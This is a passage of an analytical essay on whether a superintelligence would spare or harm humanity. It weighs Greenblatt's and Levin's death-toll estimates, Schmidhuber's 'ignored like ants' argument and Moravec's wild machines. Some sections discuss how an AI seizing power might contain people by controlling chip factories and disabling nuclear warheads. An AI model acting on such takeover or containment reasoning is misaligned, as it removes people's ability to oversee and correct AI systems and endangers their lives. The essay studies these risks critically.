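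### Estimates of the dead

Greenblatt's 2025 post is the most detailed attempt to turn these considerations into probabilities. He estimates that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25 percent. He calls the post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic, but he shows how he gets the numbers.

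He first estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large part of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. He puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at 85 percent, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at 20 percent, because the AIs might be impatient, be racing each other, or never get round to something so unimportant to them. That leaves a chance of about 70 percent that a small motive exists and works. To reach 25 percent, he also allows for a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motive and some chance that the AIs don't want to expand quickly.

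He then adds perhaps a 4 percent chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or remake them beyond recognition. The takeover could also be deadly, because killing people may make it easier to win. He guesses that if industry doesn't cause extinction, the takeover kills about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Together, these risks give the 25 percent chance of extinction. In the other 75 percent of cases, about 35 percent of people die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of humanity.

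Under Soares's post, he first guessed that there was a 50 percent chance that AIs would kill more than 99 percent of people after a takeover, and later lowered this to about 20 percent. After publishing the 2025 post, he became less optimistic and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to about 35 percent. The reader who proposed scoring deaths and stars thought there was only a 10 to 15 percent chance that AIs would have any reason to keep people alive.

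In a longer reply published on LessWrong in 2026, John Clark Levin expects either few deaths or near-total extinction, and thinks the death of about half of humanity is unlikely. He argues that people who saw that the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either defeat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He adds that hospitals, power grids and armies protect people well until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. He compares this to airliner crashes, which seldom kill about half of those on board.

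Levin gives a 63 percent chance that superintelligence kills less than 1 percent of people, a 29 percent chance that it kills nearly everyone or leaves a few in something like a zoo, and an 8 percent chance of anything in between. He expects a takeover to kill about 89 percent of people, but that figure seems to follow largely from what he counts as a takeover. Dividing the expected deaths by the 37 percent of cases in which more than 1 percent of people die gives 89 percent, which leaves no room for a takeover that most people survive. Greenblatt considers such takeovers quite likely. Levin's argument about resistance is stronger than his overall estimate, because it covers a difficulty that calculations about sunlight and galaxies leave out. Before an AI can spare people with few resources, it has to make them harmless without killing them, and that may be hard for an AI that is only somewhat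 stronger than they are.

These numbers aren't based on data, since nothing like an AI takeover has happened, so the reasoning behind them is more useful here. Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky that if AIs held all power and had no motive to keep humans alive, and nobody gave them one, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of the AIs' industry. His more hopeful estimates come entirely from the chance that AIs would have or be given such a motive.

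### Earth as a scientific reserve

An AI would spare Earth out of kindness only if it valued kindness, and Schmidhuber's curiosity reward doesn't include that. Trade or caution could give even an indifferent AI a reason to spare Earth, but only if some other party cares about people and can offer the AI something or threaten it. Curiosity alone might lead the AI to keep Earth to study it.

Sparing Earth is easier to justify for an AI that seeks compression progress than for one with most other goals. The shopper in the commenter's example buys only peaches because his fifth peach is as good as his first. For a machine that seeks compression progress in the real world, the billionth red dwarf star resembles the others and adds almost nothing to what it knows. Losing 30 billion stars to a delay may therefore reduce its learning very little, while Earth might have the only life within reach.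 Sparing the planet for a month, or even ten years, could then easily be worthwhile. This is the best case for Schmidhuber's conclusion, but it depends on the AI being interested in Earth, whereas he relies on its lack of interest.

The argument that a curious AI would spare Earth to study it doesn't work for a machine that makes its own encrypted puzzles, since any star would suit it equally well. The argument also has to hold during the first years of growth, when delay would set the machine back most, and a reserve could be much smaller than a planet. Greenblatt notes that an AI with a slight motive to keep people alive might boil the oceans and house people in shelters. A machine that wanted to watch a civilisation develop undisturbed would have a reason not to do this.

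The reserve would also not outlast the AIs' interest in life, which Schmidhuber expects to fade. If they had spread to other galaxies by then, giving up Earth's sunlight would be equivalent to a delay of 0.04 trillionths of a second. But without curiosity, kindness or payment from a third party, they would have no reason to accept even that delay.

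## Is it safe to be ignored?

Schmidhuber expects a superintelligence to have no reason to bother people, so he doesn't think they will need its kindness. His evidence is that people are much smarter than ants and frogs, yet the world is still full of both. When an interviewer for The Hindu asked him in 2017 whether humans could go extinct as the Neanderthals did, he said no and cited the survival of frogs.

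### Ants, frogs and wild mammals

Schmidhuber's claim about the weight of the world's ants, which he repeated in the interview with BCG, was widely believed but rested on thin evidence. Ecologists had mostly started from a 1960 estimate of the number of insects in the world, which its author had extrapolated from southeastern England, and assumed that a certain percentage were ants. The first published count of the world's ants appeared in a children's book in 1983, according to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022). Later estimates of the ants' combined weight ranged from 5 to 100 million tonnes of carbon, compared with about 60 million for humans.

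In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022) instead combined 489 studies in which ecologists had counted ants. They estimate that there are 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for every person, containing about 12 million tonnes of carbon. By this estimate, ants weigh a fifth as much as humanity. They think the true figure is higher, because they had to leave out underground ants. Fayle and Klimes add that it could also be lower, since ecologists have probably sampled unspoilt places more often. But the figures for soil animals in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, by Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), imply a similar total of about 10 million tonnes of carbon in ants. Schmidhuber's comparison was therefore off by a factor of about five, though the better data appeared only after he made it.

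Ants still weigh about a fifth as much as humanity, so the correction barely weakens his argument. A more serious problem is that ants are an unusually favourable example. They are tiny, breed quickly, and can nest under a pavement. Even so, Schultheiss and colleagues found that traps in urban green spaces catch about a sixth as many ants as traps in savannas. Humans are large mammals that need farmland and fresh water, and other large mammals have fared much worse than ants.

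Wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and their domesticated mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes. The total weight of wild mammals has fallen by about 70 percent, to 60 million tonnes, according to the Weizmann Institute, whose researchers worked on the study. Some of this loss came from hunting, including whaling, so not all of it resulted from humans ignoring animals. On land, wild species now make up only 2 percent of all mammals by weight, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight of all wild mammals on Earth* (2025).

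These figures are uncertain. Santini and colleagues estimated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species by extrapolating from local population densities. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) rejected this estimate in *Reply to Santini et al* because the method implies unreasonably large populations. Even 55 million tonnes is only a twentieth of the weight of humans and their animals.

Frogs support Schmidhuber's claim less well than ants do. *Ongoing declines for the world's amphibians in the face of emerging threats* (Luedtke, Chanson and colleagues, 2023) covers 8,011 species of frogs, salamanders and their relatives. About 41 percent are at risk of extinction, a higher share than in any other class of vertebrates. Biologists have documented 37 extinctions, fewer than one in 200 of the species assessed. Schmidhuber is right that people haven't wiped out the frogs, but they have put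 a large share of them in danger without meaning to. One frog, *Craugastor myllomyllon*, probably died out because farms spread over its habitat.

Schmidhuber conceded this in the same answer to The Hindu. He said people are responsible for the "accidental extermination" of many species they don't know exist. *Circling the drain* puts the number of vertebrate species recorded as extinct, or extinct in the wild, over the past 520 years at a little under 700, and many more losses have surely gone unnoticed. Schmidhuber added that at least there would be no "silly conflict" like the ones in Arnold Schwarzenegger's films. This may be true, but the interviewer had asked whether humans could go extinct, and accidental extermination is one way that could happen.

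Humans are harder to wipe out than many threatened frogs, which may live on a single mountain or island. People live on every continent and can store food and build shelters, so no local disaster would kill them all. But a planet-wide change might, such as heat from a rapidly growing machine economy.

### The anthill and the dam

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces answers that the physicist Stephen Hawking gave on Reddit seven months after Schmidhuber's. When a teacher complained that the media present the danger as "evil AI", Hawking agreed that this was misleading and said that the real risk "isn't malice but competence". He wrote that somebody in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but will still flood an anthill that is in the way.

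On Reddit, Schmidhuber had allowed for one exception, the few ants that invade people's homes. Hawking's ants haven't invaded any homes; they are living where they always have when somebody decides to use the valley.

Both men are right about ants. Ice-free land has an average of about 150 million ants per square kilometre, so a reservoir of 1,000 square kilometres drowns about 150 billion. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of the world's ants, a share equal to about 60,000 people, and the species in the valley probably live elsewhere too. Ants have survived human engineering because each project covers so little of the planet. Whether people would survive a superintelligence's engineering depends on how much of the surface it used. Solar panels covering an area the size of Africa would take up about a fifth of all land, and much of the best land for them is also good for farming.

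When Tegmark told the story himself, in Scientific American's *Max Tegmark on the Threat of a Robot Takeover*, the person in charge discovers the anthill just before turning on the water. Choosing another valley might have been easy at the planning stage, but once the dam is finished, saving the ants means abandoning it. An engineer who cared about ants would have looked for them before building, but an indifferent one has no reason to.

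### Shared goals and shared needs

Schmidhuber gave the general principle behind his examples in an interview with The Hindu, saying that people should be afraid of somebody "When you share goals and have to fight for it." Man's worst enemy is therefore another man, but so is his best friend, because shared goals can lead to love as well as war. Teslarati also quotes him saying that people should worry about beings who are similar to them.

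But "sharing a goal" can describe two different situations. Two parents who want their daughter to recover from an illness share a goal in the strict sense. The same outcome would satisfy both, so they have nothing to fight about. Two politicians who each want to be president have similar goals, but they come into conflict because only one of them can have the job. Beings whose goals have nothing in common can come into conflict for the same reason, if they both need something only one of them can have.

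A rancher wants to sell beef, and a frog needs somewhere to lay its eggs. Neither cares about the other's aim, but both use the same wet field, so the frog loses if the rancher drains it. Most of the damage people do to wildlife happens this way. According to *Livestock–wildlife interactions*, livestock occupies over a quarter of the world's land, and the global decline in biodiversity comes mainly from changes in land use and other human impacts. *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines* still ranks habitat loss as the leading threat to amphibians. Luedtke and colleagues found that climate change has recently done slightly more than habitat loss to worsen the status of species, but people can cause either harm without wanting anything that frogs want.

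Premise 5 requires that humans and superintelligences have few needs in common, but Schmidhuber offers evidence only that they will have few final goals in common. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model shows that needs alone can lead an agent to use up a region it doesn't care about.

Much of Schmidhuber's point still holds. People enslave, humiliate and take revenge on other people because they want something from them, such as labour, status or obedience. The rancher wants nothing from the frogs and won't chase the ones that hop away. An indifferent superintelligence would have no motive to rule, convert or punish people. Schmidhuber is also right to call the plot of *The Matrix*, in which machines live off the energy of human brains, the stupidest ever, since keeping a person alive takes more energy than the brain gives out. If the machines left some places unused, people there might live undisturbed,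 as crows and foxes do in cities. So indifference makes cruelty and domination less likely, but does little to prevent the loss of farmland.

Similarity has also protected people from one another. Two farmers who quarrel over a well can bargain, go to court, or threaten to poison it, because each understands what the other wants and can offer or withhold it. A frog can't do any of this with a rancher. Beings with nothing in common may have less reason to fight, but when they need the same field, they also have fewer ways to settle the dispute.

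### Could an AI afford to ignore people?

Ants can't do much to people, and they can't create new people. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Vincent Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow made humans serve them. He admits that the comparison breaks down because humans and ants both evolved, whereas AI is "of our own creation". This difference is also a problem for Schmidhuber because, as Soares points out, people could build a second superintelligence, which might compete with the first for the same energy.

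Humans also have about 12,000 nuclear warheads, and during the start-up phase they would operate many of the power stations and chip factories the machines needed. Schmidhuber's principle is about whether the AIs would have a reason to start a fight, but humans could start one. Even if the machines ignored people, some people would try to switch them off.

People have tried to exterminate ants that interfered with them. In 1957 the US government began a campaign to eradicate the red fire ant, a stinging species from South America that damages crops and electrical equipment. Aircraft spread poison over millions of acres of the South for two decades. The poison killed a lot of wildlife, and the fire ants are now more widespread than when the campaign began. The ants survived because people lacked the ability to eradicate them, which a superintelligence might have.

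One reply is that a far stronger AI wouldn't need to kill anyone to be safe. It wouldn't have to watch everybody, because building a rival AI takes many thousands of advanced chips and a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the chips. It could control the chip factories, disable the warheads, and leave the rest of human life alone. In *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, predicts that people will do little serious harm in a world where cheap superhuman robots work as "sleepless sentries". Robots that stop people from harming one another could also stop them from harming an AI.

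Containing people would be much harder in the early years, when an AI that missed a single missile silo or hidden data centre could lose everything. An indifferent AI would choose to contain people only if that were easier or safer than killing them.

An AI that kept people under guard would not be ignoring them. It would have to know where the chips and warheads were, decide what people could build, and stop them when they disobeyed. People might otherwise live comfortably. But in that case, Schmidhuber's picture, in which the machines have "very little, if anything, to do with humans", could come true only after the machines had taken away people's power to oppose them.

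### When most leave and some stay

The argument so far has been about one superintelligence, but Schmidhuber expects a great many. He gave his bleakest account of them in a 2011 email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. When asked how likely badly made AI was to wipe people out, he answered, "Low for the next few months."

The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before building a machine with general intelligence. Schmidhuber replied by quoting one of his papers, which says such attempts "seem doomed". A reader later raised this remark with him on Reddit. He added that once somebody publishes a practical recipe for a self-improving machine, the laws of physics and the available physical resources will determine which of its users' many goals help some AIs multiply and dominate the others. He asked which values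 are good, and answered, "The survivors will define this in hindsight, since only survivors promote their values."

One reader was shocked that Schmidhuber hadn't concluded that nobody should publish the recipe. Another noticed a tension between this view and his answer to a different question, in which he said it was highly probable that, within the next few decades, an AI would improve itself to massively superhuman intelligence in hours or days. An AI that far ahead might stop its rivals before they could compete. Natural selection among many AIs would then never begin, and Earth's future would depend on that one AI's goals.

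If there are many AIs, though, the 2011 answer undermines the reassurance he gave four years later. A few machines that left and multiplied could fill the galaxy, and the same reasoning applies to Earth. If any machines stay and multiply, their descendants will eventually make up nearly all the machines on Earth, and it won't matter to people there that most AIs are elsewhere. Similarly, more than 50 million people emigrated from Europe between 1820 and 1930, yet Europe's population more than doubled over the same period.

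Suppose 999 out of every 1,000 machines leave, and the rest double in number every year. In ten years there will be as many machines on Earth as before the departure. If they double every five years, it will take fifty years. The machines that stay will also be the ones that found a use for Earth.

The more kinds of AI there are, the more likely it is that some will stay. If each kind has a 1 percent chance of wanting to use Earth, and their goals are independent, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 100 kinds will want to. With 1,000 kinds it is almost certain. The true chance would be lower because many AIs would come from similar methods and data, so their goals wouldn't be independent, but Schmidhuber expects trillions of different AIs.

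Earth's value to an AI also depends on how many AIs there are. The sunlight reaching Earth would be negligible to a single AI with all the Sun's output, but it may be a large gain for one of many AIs that share that output equally.

| AIs sharing the Sun's output | Earth's sunlight compared with each AI's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2,200,000,000 |
| 1 million | 1/2,200 |
| 1 billion | about half |
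| 1 trillion | 450 times as much |

If there were a trillion AIs, taking Earth's "puny territory" would make a typical one 450 times richer. The AIs as a group would still lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, but each would be tempted to take it before another did.

### Moravec's wildlife

More than twenty years before Schmidhuber, Moravec described a similar future that ends badly for Earth. He expected robots to replace human workers over the first half of the twenty-first century. People would live on taxes from fully automated companies, and the software controlling those companies would have laws built into it. High taxes on large, dangerous facilities would push research into space, where machines could build almost anything, starting from a small "seed" colony on an asteroid.

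At first the colonies would obey their parent companies on Earth, but some of those companies would then go bankrupt. Their space divisions would have no customers or taxes and would rarely meet a situation their inbuilt laws covered. The divisions would also redesign themselves without direction from human voters, so the laws would matter less and less. In *Superhumanism*, Charles Platt's 1995 profile in Wired, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

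Nobody in this story builds a machine to escape. The machines go free because a company fails, as companies often do.

As Platt tells it, the wild machines then use up nearby material, catch all the available sunlight and expand toward Earth, until they are tempted to use the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions", Moravec told him, though he expected the takeover to be "swift and painless". He was cheerful about this because he thought of the robots as humanity's children. He also thought they would be interested enough in their origins to re-create human society as a simulation, which would take very little of their resources.

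Moravec's machines leave Earth, as Schmidhuber hopes, but the danger comes when they return. Moravec's earlier essay *Pigs in Cyberspace* explains why they might come back when there is so much room farther out. As the robots expand, the undeveloped frontier becomes a smaller share of their territory, so their success depends more and more on making better use of the matter they already have.

The arithmetic supports him. An industry that started with humanity's present energy use and doubled every year would need the Sun's entire output after 44 years. By then its fastest probes could have reached only the nearest stars. The volume of space that machines can reach grows at most with the cube of time, which steady doubling soon outpaces. Emigration would therefore do little to reduce demand for the solar system's resources. Growth would have to slow, and machines that still wanted more would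 look for unused resources nearby, and Earth would be one of the few left.

### Law and rivalry

Moravec didn't think this outcome was inevitable, at least not in *The Age of Robots*. He proposed building laws into every company, including "police" clauses that would make law-abiding companies act together against outlaws, by withholding services or by force. Other clauses would make companies that grew too large split into competing ones. The police clauses could be extended into a planetary defence against machines in space. People could turn themselves into powerful robots, but they would have to give up their legal standing as humans and leave Earth.

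He also thought that wild machines might behave better than their name suggests. Beings that live very long and remember everyone they deal with have good reason to be trustworthy, because nobody makes agreements with a known cheat. An AI that broke a treaty to seize Earth would show every other AI that it could not be trusted. This protects Earth only if such a treaty exists. Machines can be honest with one another and still agree to divide up a planet that belongs to none of them, as the European powers did with much of Africa in the 1880s.

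Rivals sometimes leave a place alone. In 1959 twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed a treaty that set aside their claims to Antarctica and banned military bases there. Each preferred to leave the continent empty rather than race for it. AIs might treat Earth the same way, especially if a war over it would weaken everyone involved. Moravec told Platt that robots would seldom fight because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". But reluctance to fight helps whoever already holds the territory. Antarctica had no permanent inhabitants and little that anyone could profitably extract, whereas Earth would have machines on it from the beginning. Their rivals might not think removing them was worth a war.

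Having many kinds of AI could help people as well as endanger them. If each kind has a 1 percent chance of wanting to protect Earth, then among 1,000 independent kinds at least one almost certainly does. That AI could be very effective, because with 1 percent of the Sun's output it would have 22 million times as much energy as Earth receives, far more than any machine running on the planet's sunlight. But it would have to grow that large before another AI ruined Earth, and machines that used Earth freely would have an advantage early on.

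Platt objected that Moravec's police clauses were a second set of rules to repair the damage when robots broke the first. Moravec admitted, "It is unstable", and said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and their laws. He expected this to be the most important thing humanity ever did. Such care is hard to imagine under Schmidhuber's 2011 forecast, because anyone with a copy of the recipe could leave the laws out.

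In one of Conitzer's stories, humans have spread to other planets, where they work on preventing new ant diseases, deflecting meteorites and, one day, moving Earth to safety as the Sun changes. These humans are as expansionist as any machine Schmidhuber describes, yet the ants, who don't know what a planet is, live on undisturbed. The humans are devoted to the ants, so the ants are safe without laws to protect them.
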